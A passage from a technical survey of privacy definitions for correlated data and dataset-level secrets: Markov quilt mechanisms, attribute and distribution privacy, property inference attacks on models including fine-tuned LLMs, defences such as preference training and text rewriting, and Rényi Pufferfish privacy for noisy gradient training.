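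An ε of 10 gives almost no protection, since it lets the odds change by a factor of about 22,000. At ε = 1, ln 6 is too large, so the search treats all three readings as nearby. The noise is then Lap(3), the same as for group differential privacy. The mechanism helps only when the series is long enough to contain readings that the secret reading barely affects.

### Why a longer series needs no more noise

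Bai and colleagues derive a formula for the max-influence in a two-state chain. The table applies it to long series in which both states are equally common, with ε = 1. The last column is the average error in the published share of time spent sitting.

| Chance that a reading matches the one before | Nearby readings | Noise scale for a count | Error with 10,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 points |
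| 60% | 3 | 3.6 | 0.04 points |
| 90% | 23 | 32 | 0.3 points |
| 99% | 265 | 364 | 3.6 points |

With group differential privacy, the error would be 100 percentage points in every row. With 100,000 readings, the noise scales in the table would stay the same, so the errors in the last column would fall to a tenth of those shown. Song and colleagues prove more generally that once a series is long enough, the scale stays below a constant that depends only on ε and the prior set. They relate this constant to the mixing time, the number of steps a chain needs before its starting state hardly matters.

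The proof requires that every state can eventually lead to every other and that the chain doesn't run in a fixed cycle. If Bob strictly alternated between two activities, any one reading would reveal all the others, so no split would help.

Recording more often during the same week doesn't improve accuracy much either. If a tracker takes readings twice as often, each reading is more likely to match the one before it, and about twice as many readings count as nearby, so the noise roughly doubles along with the number of readings. Accuracy improves when the data cover a longer period.

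### Tests on activity and electricity records

Song and colleagues tested two versions of the mechanism. The exact version calculates the max-influence for every split it considers. The approximate version uses an upper limit on the max-influence, based on the long-run share of the rarest state and on the eigengap, which is larger when influence fades faster. This version may add more noise than necessary, but the privacy guarantee still holds.

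The activity data came from 40 cyclists, 16 older women and 36 overweight women, who wore sensors for seven days. The sensors recorded one of four activities about every 12 seconds while the person was awake, giving more than 9,000 readings per person on average. The researchers published either one histogram for a whole group or one for each person. They measured the error by adding up the differences between the published and true shares of the four activities. Two true histograms can differ by at most 2 on this measure. The results are averages over 20 trials at ε = 1:

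| Histogram | Differential privacy | Group differential privacy | Quilt, approximate | Quilt, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cyclists | 0.2918 | 0.0834 | 0.0107 | 0.0074 |
| All older women | 0.8746 | 0.1138 | 0.0156 | 0.0098 |
| All overweight women | 0.4763 | 0.0458 | 0.0048 | 0.0033 |
| One cyclist | – | 2.3157 | 0.6319 | 0.4077 |
| One older woman | – | 1.7860 | 0.2790 | 0.1742 |
| One overweight woman | – | 1.1492 | 0.1967 | 0.1316 |

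Differential privacy hides everything about a person, including how they spent the week overall, while the quilt mechanism hides only single moments, so their columns are not directly comparable. Group differential privacy does better than differential privacy here because Song and colleagues treated any gap of more than ten minutes in the data as the start of a new, independent series, so the method had to hide only the longest unbroken stretch. The assumption of independence is doubtful, since someone who was sitting before a short gap may well be sitting after it.

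The group histograms are very accurate, with an error of about 0.2 percentage points per activity for the cyclists. For a single cyclist, the error is about 10 points per activity, which is small enough to tell someone who sits all day from someone who rarely does, but too large to detect a modest change from one week to the next.

The mechanism did much better on the electricity data, which formed a far longer series. They recorded one Vancouver-area household's power use every minute for about two years, or roughly a million readings. The histogram had 51 bands of 200 watts each. At ε = 1, the total error was 0.0188 for the exact version, 0.0614 for the approximate version and 102.9 for group differential privacy. The shares in the histogram add up to 1, so an error of 102.9 makes the result meaningless. The exact version's error averages about six hours per band over the two years, so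 its histogram would show common levels of use accurately but could hide a level that the household reached for only an hour or two.

On a desktop computer, the exact version took between 0.6 and 1.5 seconds to calculate the noise for each activity group and 282 seconds for the electricity data. The approximate version took less than 0.01 seconds for each activity group and 0.06 seconds for the electricity data. Song and colleagues recommend the exact version for medium-sized problems with few states. They suggest the approximate version for larger problems, because a long series makes up for the extra noise.

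### A prior estimated from the same data

In both tests, the prior set contained a single Markov chain, and Song and colleagues estimated its transition matrix from the records they were protecting. They used a single chain because searching a large set would have been too slow for the exact version and for a rival method by Ghosh and Kleinberg. The rival method did not work on either dataset.

The proof of privacy assumes that the data holder fixes the noise scale without looking at the data, but here the scale depends on the confidential records. In the two-state example, an outsider who saw a scale of 364 instead of 32 could infer that the person rarely changes activity. Keeping the scale secret wouldn't solve this. A household never uses some of the 51 power bands, so the published values for those bands are pure noise, and an outsider could estimate the scale from them. The privacy guarantee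 doesn't cover this leak, though the leak may be small.

A data holder could instead estimate the chain from other people's records, or add noise to the estimate. *Differentially Private Data-Driven Markov Chain Modeling* (2026) takes the second approach and protects each row of the transition matrix. But its guarantee covers individual events, so applied to one person's readings, it would have the same weakness as hiding one reading at a time. *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains* (2026) also considers hiding a user's whole series. Replacing a series of T readings can change the table of transition counts by up to 2(T − 1), so this protection needs data from many users, which a single household doesn't have.

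Using one chain also makes the mechanism look more accurate than it would be in practice. A data holder who knew only that readings match the previous one between 90% and 99% of the time would have to add enough noise for 99%, about eleven times as much as for 90%. Song and colleagues tested wider prior sets, but only on simulated two-state series of 100 readings. The error rose as the set grew, though the mechanism still worked for sets too wide for Ghosh and Kleinberg's method. Where both methods worked, the quilt mechanism was clearly better in some settings and somewhat worse in others.

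A chain with one fixed transition matrix also does not account for the time of day. Someone asleep at 3 a.m. is much more likely to stay still than someone sitting at noon, and an outsider who knows this has a different prior from the one in the experiments.

### Withholding readings instead of adding noise

Some data holders would rather omit a reading than publish a false one. In *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect*, Maßny, Bitar and colleagues (2025) studied how many records in a two-state Markov chain can be published exactly while protecting one of them. Their baseline follows the quilt idea by withholding every record near the secret one and publishing the rest.

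Maßny and colleagues show that a method can publish more than the baseline by taking the actual values into account. In their example there are two records, the first is secret, and ε = 0.5, so the odds on the first may change by a factor of at most 1.65. A 1 in the second record changes those odds by a factor of 2, which is too much, while a 0 changes them by a factor of only 1.5. The baseline has to withhold the second record in both cases. Maßny and colleagues publish it when it is 0, except that they withhold one 0 in eight so that a blank doesn't always mean 1. The second record then appears 58% of the time. The method gains nothing when the two states are equally common, because both values then reveal the same amount.

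A person may also produce several series at once. *Correlated-Sequence Differential Privacy* (2025) models these as linked Markov chains and finds that a stronger link between the series can reduce worst-case leakage.

### Emails and epidemics

*On Privacy and Confidentiality of Communications in Organizational Graphs* (Shafieinejad, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2021) adapted the quilt mechanism to a company's emails. The network had 393 people and 21,312 links between people who had written to each other. The secret was whether the messages on a link contained a particular word, such as "acquisition". A link was about ten times as likely to contain a word if a neighbouring link contained it.

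They assumed that a link affects only the links next to it. Depending on how they modelled an outsider's knowledge, the noise had to cover a change of 558 to 960 links, compared with 1,883 for group differential privacy. Even at ε = 100, which allows almost any change in the odds, this was too much noise for useful word counts. About half the published counts were negative, as would be expected from pure noise around zero. When they used the method to publish a list of words in use, it produced 117 to 229 words, compared with 42 for group differential privacy and about 24,800 when they ignored correlation.

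The assumption about neighbouring links also leaves out part of the risk. In the chain of three readings, the first affects the third through the middle one, and the max-influence between them is about 0.98. Shafieinejad and colleagues set the corresponding term to zero for everything beyond a link's neighbours, though they acknowledge that real correlations may reach further.

In *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes*, Yang-Zhao and Ng (2024) changed the secret instead of modelling the correlation. Their program learns to control an epidemic by choosing whom to quarantine. At each step, it receives a noisy histogram of the health of a random sample of people. Hiding whether Alice is infected could require enough noise to make the histogram useless, so they hide only whether she was in the samples, and when. Ordinary differential privacy across all the steps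 is enough for this, whatever an outsider believes about how the disease spreads, because in their model the chance of being sampled doesn't depend on anyone's health. As with the flu count, an outsider could still infer Alice's illness from other people's.

### Checking a mechanism automatically

In *Verifying Pufferfish Privacy in Hidden Markov Models*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2020) use hidden Markov models to check a mechanism for mistakes. In such a model, an outsider sees outputs that depend on the state of a Markov chain, but not the state itself. Here the hidden states represent the confidential data and the mechanism's steps, and the outputs are what the data holder publishes. Their tool, FAIER, searches for a series of outputs whose probabilities under two secrets differ by more than a factor of e^ε. They prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case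 quickly, but most of their small examples took less than two seconds.

One example is a small version of the flu problem in which two people always catch a disease together. The noise satisfies differential privacy with a factor of 2, but FAIER found an output that violates this limit.

It also found a fault unrelated to correlation. Computers can't produce continuous noise, so programmers often replace Laplace noise with a discrete version. Liu, Wang and Zhang did this with Above Threshold, a standard algorithm that compares a series of answers with a limit and stops at the first one whose noisy value is high enough. Their straightforward discrete version gave no privacy.

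## Hiding the make-up of a whole dataset

A hospital publishes averages for the adults it is treating for a virus, including a height of 67.7 inches and a weight of 185 pounds. It doesn't say how many of them are men, because there is too little evidence to tell whether the virus is more common in one sex. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2022), in *Attribute Privacy*, use this example to show how the averages can give the mix away. Public figures put the average man at 68.9 inches and 200 pounds and the average woman at 64.2 inches and 169 pounds. An outsider can look for the share of men that would produce the hospital's numbers:

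from height: (67.7 − 64.2) / (68.9 − 64.2) = 3.5 / 4.7, or about 74% men

from weight: (185 − 169) / (200 − 169) = 16 / 31, or about 52% men

Both calculations assume that the patients weigh the same on average as other people of their sex. If that were true and 74% of them were men, their expected average weight would be 192 pounds, 7 more than the hospital reported. The virus may make people lose weight, or the gap may be due to chance. If weight has a standard deviation of 40 pounds within each sex, the average for 100 patients typically differs from the expected value by 4 pounds, which changes the estimated share of men by 13 percentage points.

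Outsiders will conclude that the virus mostly affects men if they trust the height figure, but not if they trust the weight figure. Zhang and colleagues worry about such unfounded conclusions, which can do damage even when they are wrong. To prevent them, the hospital has to decide which beliefs about sex, height and weight to guard against.

Here the secret is the overall pattern in the data, and working it out is called property inference. In the flu count and activity record examples, the data holder wanted to publish the overall pattern, and the secret was a fact about one person or one moment.

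### Telling two training sets apart

A trained model can reveal the make-up of its training data in much the same way as the hospital's averages. Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, describe the original form of property inference as a test between two possible worlds. As a game, it has three steps:

1. The trainer flips a coin to choose between two mixes, such as 30% women or 70% women.
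2. The trainer draws records with that mix and trains a model on them.
3. The adversary examines the model and guesses which mix the trainer used.

Random guessing is right half the time. If the smaller share is zero, the adversary is trying to find out whether the training data contained any such records.

The adversary can train other models, called shadow models, on similar records mixed in known proportions. Because the adversary knows the proportions used for each shadow model, a second algorithm can learn which features of a model change with the mix. The adversary can then use that algorithm to infer the proportions in the target model's training data.

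Ateniese and colleagues described the first attack of this kind in 2013. One property they considered was whether a classifier's training data included Google traffic (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025, *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*). The attack used a second algorithm that took the models' internal parameters as input. Later researchers found this approach worked poorly for deep neural networks, which have too many parameters to compare directly, so they looked for simpler features.

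Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, showed that language models can leak the same kind of information through the text they generate. They fine-tuned three small open models (trained them further) on conversations between patients and doctors. Each training set had 6,500 conversations, and the patient was a woman in 30%, 50% or 70% of them.

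One of their attacks gives the model an opening line, has it complete the text thousands of times, and counts how many of the invented patients are women. The other uses shadow models to learn how the frequency of words such as "his" and "female" changes with the share of women. The table gives the average error for Llama-3, in percentage points. Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 13.3 points.

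| Method | Model trained on both sides of the conversation | Model trained only on the doctor's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for the percentage | 12.7 | 13.0 |
| Counting invented patients | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Word frequencies and shadow models | 3.9 | 8.8 |

Patients usually reveal their sex in what they write. A model fine-tuned to write both sides of the conversation therefore closely reproduces the proportion of men and women in its fine-tuning data. If the model learned to write only the doctor's side, it relies on its earlier training when it generates a patient. Before fine-tuning, women made up 63% to 68% of the patients that the three models generated.

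Diagnoses appear on both sides of the conversation, so counting worked better for some of them. Mental disorders made up 5.1% of a larger training set, and the estimates from Llama-3 were off by 0.6 points with one kind of training and 1.4 with the other. For childbirth, which made up 10.6% of the data, the estimates were off by 4.6 and 7.7 points, perhaps because earlier safety training had made the model less likely to write about the subject.

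*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, included a harder target. The group fine-tuned a newer model on medical calculations and tried to infer what share of the training records involved a particular kidney formula. The true share was 3%, 5% or 7%. Counting was off by 1.0 percentage points on average, against 1.3 for always answering 5%, so the model revealed very little in this case.

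### Why differential privacy leaves the mix exposed

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the output. Raising the share of women among 6,500 patients from 30% to 70% means changing 2,600 records, so the output could change an outsider's odds between the two shares by a factor of up to e^(2600ε). Even at ε = 0.1, this limit allows an outsider to become nearly certain which share is correct. If a hospital added Lap(1) noise to its published count of women, the noise would have a standard deviation of 1.4 women, or about 0.02 percentage points in the share of women.

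Randomly changing each record separately doesn't hide a dataset's make-up either. Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026) explain in *QuanText* that these changes largely cancel out when someone adds up the records. They used differentially private methods to generate artificial tweets and medical conversations, with ε between 1 and 4. An attacker could still closely estimate the proportions in the original data, and changing ε made little difference.

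Group differential privacy could hide all 2,600 changes, but at ε = 1 it would add noise with a scale of 2,600 to a count that can't exceed 6,500. Deleting the sensitive column doesn't work either, as the hospital's averages showed.

### Secrets about a sample and secrets about its source

An earlier version of *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2021) uses Pufferfish to define two guarantees. Dataset attribute privacy protects a fact about the particular records in the dataset, while distributional attribute privacy protects a fact about the population or process that produced them.

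| | Dataset attribute privacy | Distributional attribute privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | A statement about these records, such as "55% of these patients are men" | A statement about their source, such as "55% of this school's pupils are girls" |
| Discriminative pairs | Two statements about the same attribute that can't both be true | The same |
| Priors | Records are independent draws from one distribution, and attributes within a record may be related. Θ has a prior for each distribution the data holder thinks possible. | Each attribute has its own parameter, and the parameters come from a known joint distribution. Given the parameters, records and attributes are independent. |

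The hospital needs the first guarantee because it may want to hide how common a disease is among its own patients, even if people know how common it is in the country.

For the second, Zhang and colleagues describe schools that send a local council statistics on a random sample of pupils. The schools want to stay anonymous, so they leave out the number of girls, because a single-sex school would be easy to recognize. But the average height and weight could still reveal that number. The number of girls in the sample matters only because it helps someone infer the proportion of girls in the whole school.

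In a large sample the two shares are nearly equal, so the guarantees protect almost the same thing. The guarantees differ more in small samples, where the two shares can be far apart. For example, ten pupils from a school that is half girls could easily include seven girls.

Distributional attribute privacy forbids revealing the kind of pattern that Ben learned from the warfarin model. Most researchers would want a study to reveal such a pattern, but a company that has paid to find out who buys its products may want to keep its findings secret.

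Both definitions add a small allowance, δ, to the usual Pufferfish inequality:

P(M(Data) ∈ T | s₁, θ) ≤ e^ε × P(M(Data) ∈ T | s₂, θ) + δ

for every set T of possible outputs. The allowance lets a mechanism exceed the e^ε limit on rare outputs, and makes it possible to use noise that follows a bell curve.

### When the data are random enough already

To protect a fact about the records in hand, Zhang and colleagues add normally distributed noise with variance

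σ² = (cΔ / ε)² − V, where c = √(2 ln(1.25 / δ))

Here Δ is the largest difference in the expected answer between any pair of secrets. V is the smallest variance, over all the priors, that the exact answer still has once an outsider knows the secret. If σ² is zero or negative, the data holder can publish the exact answer. With several sensitive attributes, the data holder calculates σ² for each and uses the largest.

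The formula works because an outsider is comparing two bell curves of equal width whose centres are at most Δ apart. The curves must have a standard deviation of at least cΔ/ε to overlap enough. That width can come from added noise or from the outsider's uncertainty about who the patients are, so the formula subtracts the contribution of that uncertainty from the noise required.

Suppose the hospital has 100 patients and wants to stop outsiders from telling whether 45% or 55% of the patients are men. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, c is about 3.8. Suppose also that height has a standard deviation of 2.8 inches within each sex. For comparison, the hospital also publishes average blood pressure, which in this invented example is 2 points higher in men, with a standard deviation of 15 within each sex.

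| Published average | Change from 45% to 55% men | Natural variation | Standard deviation of added noise | Best guess with no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.47 inches | 0.28 inches | 1.75 inches | right 80% of the time |
| Blood pressure | 0.2 points | 1.5 points | none | right 53% of the time |

Blood pressure is so weakly related to sex that the hospital can publish the exact average. The average height needs so much added noise that the published figure would often be off by more than an inch, enough to hide most of what a doctor might want to learn from it.

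Adding patients doesn't reduce the noise needed to hide the mix. In the earlier cases, noise that protected one person became negligible in a large dataset. Here the difference in average height between the two mixes stays at 0.47 inches however many patients there are, while the natural variation in the average shrinks. The noise needed therefore rises toward a standard deviation of 1.77 inches. The hospital could publish the exact average blood pressure for up to 394 patients, but would have to add noise beyond that.

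Natural variation lets the hospital add less noise, but how much less also depends on what outsiders know. Someone who has met half the patients is less uncertain about their average height, so the hospital's calculation would add too little noise to protect the secret from that person. The formula also requires the answer to follow a normal distribution once the secret is fixed. Zhang and colleagues prove that an approximately normal distribution is enough, but with a larger ε and δ.

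The strength of the link the data holder allows for between the published and hidden attributes matters as much as ε. In another of their examples, four people each have a harmless yes-or-no attribute and a sensitive one. The data holder publishes how many have the harmless attribute and wants to hide how many have the sensitive one. If each person's chance of having the harmless attribute is between 40% and 60%, whether or not they have the sensitive one, the Wasserstein mechanism adds Lap(1/ε) noise. If the range is 30% to 70%, it adds Lap(2/ε). If any link is possible, it adds Lap(4/ε), the same as group differential privacy.

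### Attributes in a network

To protect secrets about the source of the data, Zhang and colleagues adapt the Markov quilt idea by using attributes, rather than moments in time, as separators. Their example is a school that records each pupil's family income, SAT score, sex, height and weight, and wants to hide the distribution of income. A network describes which attributes depend on which, and sex separates income and SAT scores from height and weight in it.

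The mechanism sets the noise as follows:

1. Choose separating attributes, here sex, that cut the sensitive attribute off from others.
2. Calculate the max-influence I, which limits how much the distribution of the separators can reveal about the distribution of income.
3. Find Δ, the most that the answer can change if everyone's values change in the columns that the query uses and that lie on income's side of the separators.
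4. Add Lap(Δ / (ε − I)) noise, using the separators that need the least.

Suppose the school wants to publish the number of pupils taller than 5 feet 6 inches. Height lies beyond the separator, so Δ is zero and the school can publish the exact count as long as I is below ε. The count may reveal something about the mix of boys and girls, but this can change the odds on the income distribution by a factor of at most e^I.

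Now suppose the school publishes the number of pupils who are that tall and also scored over 1,300 on the SAT. SAT scores are grouped with income, and changing all of them could raise the count from zero to the number of tall pupils, which might be the whole school. With 1,000 pupils and ε = 1, the noise has a scale of at least 1,000. The mechanism therefore answers counts like these either exactly or with too much noise to be useful.

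The school also has to know how the distributions of all five attributes depend on one another. If it left out a real link between income and height, such as better nutrition in richer families, it would publish the first count without noise, and its privacy guarantee would not be valid.

### A test on census records

Chen and Ohrimenko (2023), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, point out that these methods need restrictive assumptions and that nobody had tested them on real data. They use distribution privacy instead, which Kawamoto and Murakami introduced in 2019 to protect individual records in location services. The data holder lists possible distributions for the entire dataset and chooses the pairs that the output must not make easy to tell apart. A census office might pair the distribution it would expect if 45% of people were high earners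 with the one it would expect if 55% were. It needs to model only how the data vary with that share, so it doesn't need a network for every attribute.

If a change in the share shifts the distribution of the answers without changing its shape, noise proportional to the shift is enough. When a release contains several statistics, the shift may have a fixed direction. Suppose that when the share of high earners rises, average weekly working hours always rise by two for each year that average age rises. The data holder can then draw one random number and use it to shift both averages in that proportion. Twice the average age minus the average hours stays exact, and it needs no noise because the share of high earners doesn't affect it.

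Chen and Ohrimenko tested this on the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census. They drew groups of 100 people and published five statistics for each: average age, average years of education, average weekly hours, the number of women and the number of people who had never married. The attacker had to decide whether 45% or 55% of a group earned over $50,000. To do this, the attacker trained a logistic regression on 200 other groups whose share of high earners was known.

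With no noise, the attacker was right 75% of the time. With noise at ε = 0.1, accuracy fell to nearly 50%, no better than chance. The next table gives the combined error in the five published statistics for larger values of ε.

| Method | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on every statistic | 177 | 35 | 7.1 |
| Noise in one direction, less natural variation | 70 | 13 | 1.2 |
| Group differential privacy | 7,395 | 1,540 | 293 |

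The new methods are far more accurate than group differential privacy, but group differential privacy is itself very inaccurate. Two of the five statistics are counts out of 100, so an error of 70 would leave little of the release usable. The error grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, so at ε = 0.1, where the attack failed, even the best method would have an error of about 140.

Choosing ε = 1 keeps the error to 13, but the guarantee then allows an attacker to be right 73% of the time, barely less than the 75% achieved with no protection. A small release can't provide much accurate information about education and working hours while hiding a difference of ten high earners in a hundred.

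Hiding a smaller difference between the two shares adds less error. When the shares were no more than 12 percentage points apart, the best method added less error than ordinary differential privacy, which gives no guarantee about the share.

Chen and Ohrimenko also loosen the Wasserstein mechanism so that a rare extreme value doesn't have to determine the amount of noise. In their example, a tenth of the probability has to move a distance of 97 and the rest moves at most 1. Ignoring that tenth cuts the noise by a factor of 97 but sets δ at 0.1, which is far too high for a real release.

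### Changing what the model writes

In their 2026 study, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on medical conversations, then trained it further to bring the share of women among its invented patients close to 50%, whatever the real share was. This approach doesn't require adding noise to the data or retraining from scratch. They tried two standard preference-training methods, direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

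For the model that had learned both sides of the conversation, the error from counting patients rose from 3.5 points to 17.4 with DPO and 13.6 with GRPO. Always answering 50% would give an error of about 13 points. The error of the word-frequency attack rose less, from 3.3 points to 6.9 with DPO and 8.2 with GRPO, because the training had set the number of women without fully changing the words that went with them.

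Model quality hardly dropped. Fine-tuning had raised accuracy on the medical calculations from 17% to 37%, and it stayed at about 37% after the extra training. Discarding training records to reach the target share resulted in 35% accuracy.

An error larger than the error from guessing doesn't necessarily mean better protection. With reworded prompts, the models trained with DPO used the word "female" less often when their training data contained more women, the reverse of the pattern before the defence. This may be partly chance, since there were only nine models. But an attacker who expected an overcorrection could use the reversed pattern as evidence about the real share of women in the data.

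### Rewriting a shared collection of text

Wang and colleagues designed QuanText for data holders who share the text itself and so can't rely on retraining a model. For example, a researcher might want to share tweets while hiding how many of them concern abortion. The method first uses public data to model how topic, stance and sentiment are related. It then lists candidate mixes, finds the few closest to the real one, and picks one of those at random. Finally, a language model rewrites the tweets to fit the chosen mix, reusing phrases from the originals, so a tweet that supported a climate policy may end up opposing it.

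They measure and limit leakage by comparing an attacker's chance of naming the exact share before and after the release. If the method chooses among the k closest of γ candidates, then under ideal conditions the release can multiply that chance by at most γ/k for a single attribute.

The limit weakens quickly when attributes are related. For the tweets, stance and sentiment each depend on which of five topics a tweet is about, so the factor is (γ/k)¹¹. At the strictest setting tested, γ/k = 2, the factor is 2,048, so an attacker who started with a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming the exact share could end with a 1 in 5 chance. At γ/k = 4, the factor is over 4 million, and the limit rules out almost nothing.

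The guarantee also requires the language model to follow its instructions perfectly, and the guarantee weakens if writing style is a clue to content. Wang and colleagues accept that the link between style and content is hard to measure, so they rely mainly on experiments. Their attacker used a language model to label every published tweet and then counted the labels. As they moved from the loosest setting to the strictest, the attacker's error rose from about 1 percentage point to 10, and a combined score for text quality fell from 0.85 to 0.77.

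The released tweets may still be good for training software to recognize political language. They would be poor for studying public opinion, because the method deliberately changes how many people appear to hold each view.

### Fair fine-tuning

A model trained mostly on men may make different mistakes about women, and those mistakes are a clue to its training data. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (Naidu, 2026) proposes removing this clue by making the model fairer. The method fine-tunes the model on the group missing from its training data, mixes in some of the original data, and penalizes violations of equalized odds. A model satisfies equalized odds if, among people with the same true outcome, it gives a positive prediction equally often in both groups.

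Suppose an income model labels 80% of high-earning men as high earners but only 70% of high-earning women. If one set of high earners is 30% women and another is 70% women, the model's rate of positive predictions differs between them by 10% × 40%, or 4 points. Naidu turns this reasoning into a limit on the adversary's advantage:

advantage ≤ Δ_EO × W

where Δ_EO is the largest gap between the groups in equalized odds, and W measures how much the mix of groups differs between the two possible datasets. A model with no gap would give the adversary no advantage.

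The proof supports a narrower claim, because it compares how one model treats two sets of people, whereas the adversary in the game must distinguish models trained on two different datasets. Two models could each treat men and women identically and still differ, for example if one labelled 30% of everyone as high earners and the other 50%. An adversary who knew which dataset produced the higher rate could then win the game even though both models are perfectly fair.

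In the experiments, the adversary looks for a difference in accuracy between the groups. On Californian census records, a model trained only on men was 14.3 percentage points more accurate for one sex than the other, and fair fine-tuning cut this to 2.5. The same fine-tuning without the fairness penalty cut it to 4.2, so most of the improvement came from training on women's records. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the gap between racial groups rose from 2.0 to 3.4 points.

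These were extreme cases in which the original training data contained only one group. When Naidu trained the income model on up to 90% men, the gap was at most 1.6 points even without the defence. A stronger adversary with shadow models might still detect the mix, but Naidu did not test one. The defender also has to know which attribute the adversary is trying to infer.

### Whether leaking the mix harms anyone

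Domingo-Ferrer argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk to individuals. Learning that an image generator was trained mainly on pictures of white men may embarrass its maker, but it hardly reveals anything about a particular man in the pictures. Domingo-Ferrer also argues that European rules treat releasing a model as if it were as risky as releasing the training data, which can push developers towards protections that reduce accuracy without making anyone safer.

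Domingo-Ferrer allows one exception, which can arise in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. If a phone's training data are its owner's health readings, a property of that dataset is a fact about the owner. Abascal and colleagues studied a related case, in which a model learns from many users' photographs, and found that an attacker could often tell whether a given user's data had been used in training.

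The exception also applies outside federated learning. A share close to 0% or 100% reveals something about every member of a dataset, and a share in between can reveal a good deal if the dataset is small, as with the count of diabetics at Bob's firm. But for a hospital with thousands of patients and a moderate share, Domingo-Ferrer seems right that no single patient faces much risk.

Most people who want to hide such facts don't claim that individuals are at risk. Huang and colleagues distinguish individual privacy from the confidentiality of a dataset. A customer-service model could reveal that a company mainly serves people on low incomes, which its competitors would like to know. A hospital that treats many people with HIV might fear stigma if that became public. Zhang and colleagues give the results of a drug company's trials as another example.

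Groups can also have an interest in keeping such facts hidden, even when nobody can identify a member. Chen and Ohrimenko cite Lebanon, which has not held a national census since 1932 because the balance between its religious communities is politically sensitive. A census total could cause trouble there without revealing any individual's answer.

However, the holder of the data chooses what to hide, and its interests may conflict with those of the people the data describe. Patients wrongly diagnosed by a model trained mostly on men would benefit from knowing how it was trained. Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that their defence could hide demographic bias that ought to be public. Naidu warns of a similar misuse, in which a company does just enough fine-tuning to pass a test while its model still discriminates in ways nobody has measured.

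## Training a model with noisy gradient steps

A data holder who plans to release a model can add noise while training it to protect a secret in the data. The secret might be whether Alice has flu, in records where her having flu affects whether others have it, or a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of women. Training takes thousands of small steps that use the confidential records, and each step can leak a little about either kind of secret.

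### Clipping and noise

A model's parameters are the numbers that determine its predictions. For a given record, the gradient is a list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would change the model's error on that record. The standard method of differentially private training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random batch of B records and calculate the gradient for each.
2. Clip the gradients by scaling down any that are longer than a fixed length C.
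3. Average the clipped gradients and add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every entry.
4. Use the noisy average to move the parameters a short way in the direction that should reduce the error.

Clipping limits the influence of any one record. If gradients are clipped to length C and averaged over a batch of B records, changing one record moves the average by at most 2C/B, the distance it moves when a gradient of length C reverses direction. With C = 4 and B = 512, that is about 0.016. The data holder can use this limit to choose the amount of noise and add up the leakage over all the steps.

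Giving each step a Pufferfish guarantee is much harder. If Alice's illness could change 50 other records in the batch, the average could move 51 times as far. With the Wasserstein mechanism, the data holder might find a smaller distance, but would have to compare two distributions over every parameter at once, and the comparison would change from step to step because gradients depend on the current parameters. Gaussian noise can't satisfy the original Pufferfish inequality for any ε, since a rare extreme output can favour one secret by an arbitrarily large factor. Bai and colleagues also show that guarantees for separate releases may not add up.

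### An average instead of a worst case

Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Rényi Pufferfish Privacy*, replace the limit on every output with a limit on a kind of average called the Rényi divergence. If P and Q are the distributions of the output under two secrets, the divergence of order α is

D_α(P, Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln E_Q[(P(ω) / Q(ω))^α]

where E_Q is the average over outputs ω drawn from Q, and α is greater than 1. A larger α gives more weight to outputs that strongly favour P. As α grows without limit, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is what ordinary Pufferfish privacy restricts.

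A mechanism satisfies Rényi Pufferfish privacy with order α and limit R if

D_α(P(M(Data) | s₁, θ), P(M(Data) | s₂, θ)) ≤ R

for the same priors and discriminative pairs as ordinary Pufferfish privacy, in either order. Pierquin and colleagues write ε for this limit, but R avoids confusion with the ε that bounds the odds ratio.

They prove that adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an answer gives

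R = αW² / (2σ²)

where W is the ∞-Wasserstein distance. In the flu example with four people, W was 2. With σ = 4 and α = 2, R is 0.25. At order 2, this means that if Alice is ill, the published count multiplies an outsider's odds that she is ill by at most e^0.25, or 1.28, on average. Some counts will multiply the odds by more.

To limit those cases, the data holder can convert R into an ordinary Pufferfish guarantee with a small allowance δ and

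ε = R + ln(1/δ) / (α − 1)

If s₁ is true, the output then has at most a δ chance of multiplying the odds of s₁ by more than e^ε. With R = 0.25, α = 2 and δ = 0.001, ε is 7.2, which is a very weak guarantee. But the same noise satisfies the definition at every order α, with R = α/8, so the data holder can choose the order that gives the smallest ε. That order is about 8.4, and it gives ε = 1.98. If Alice is ill and an outsider is initially 50% sure of it, the chance that the output makes the outsider more than 88% sure is at most 1 in 1,000.

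For a single count, Laplace noise is better. Lap(2) has a standard deviation of only 2.8 and limits the change in the odds to a factor of at most 2.72. Gaussian noise is more useful when a release contains many numbers, because it only has to be scaled to the straight-line length of the change in the parameters, while Laplace noise has to be scaled to the sum of the absolute changes. For a small model with 270,000 parameters, the length can be up to 520 times smaller than the sum.

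### Large distances that are rare

Pierquin and colleagues extend Chen and Ohrimenko's idea of ignoring rare long moves to many kinds of noise. Suppose Alice's illness usually adds one or two cases, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she infects 100 people. W is then about 100. The data holder can instead leave out the longest moves, up to a total probability of δ, and calculate W from the rest.

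The method helps when the rare event is in other people's records, but not when it is the secret itself. Pierquin and colleagues seem to overlook this in their example. They publish the average of two independent salaries, each of which is usually 1 or 2 but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being 100. They report that W falls from 98 to 1. Yet their discriminative pairs include "Bob earns 100" and "Bob earns 1", and changing Bob's salary from 1 to 100 raises the average by 49.5, whatever the other salary is.

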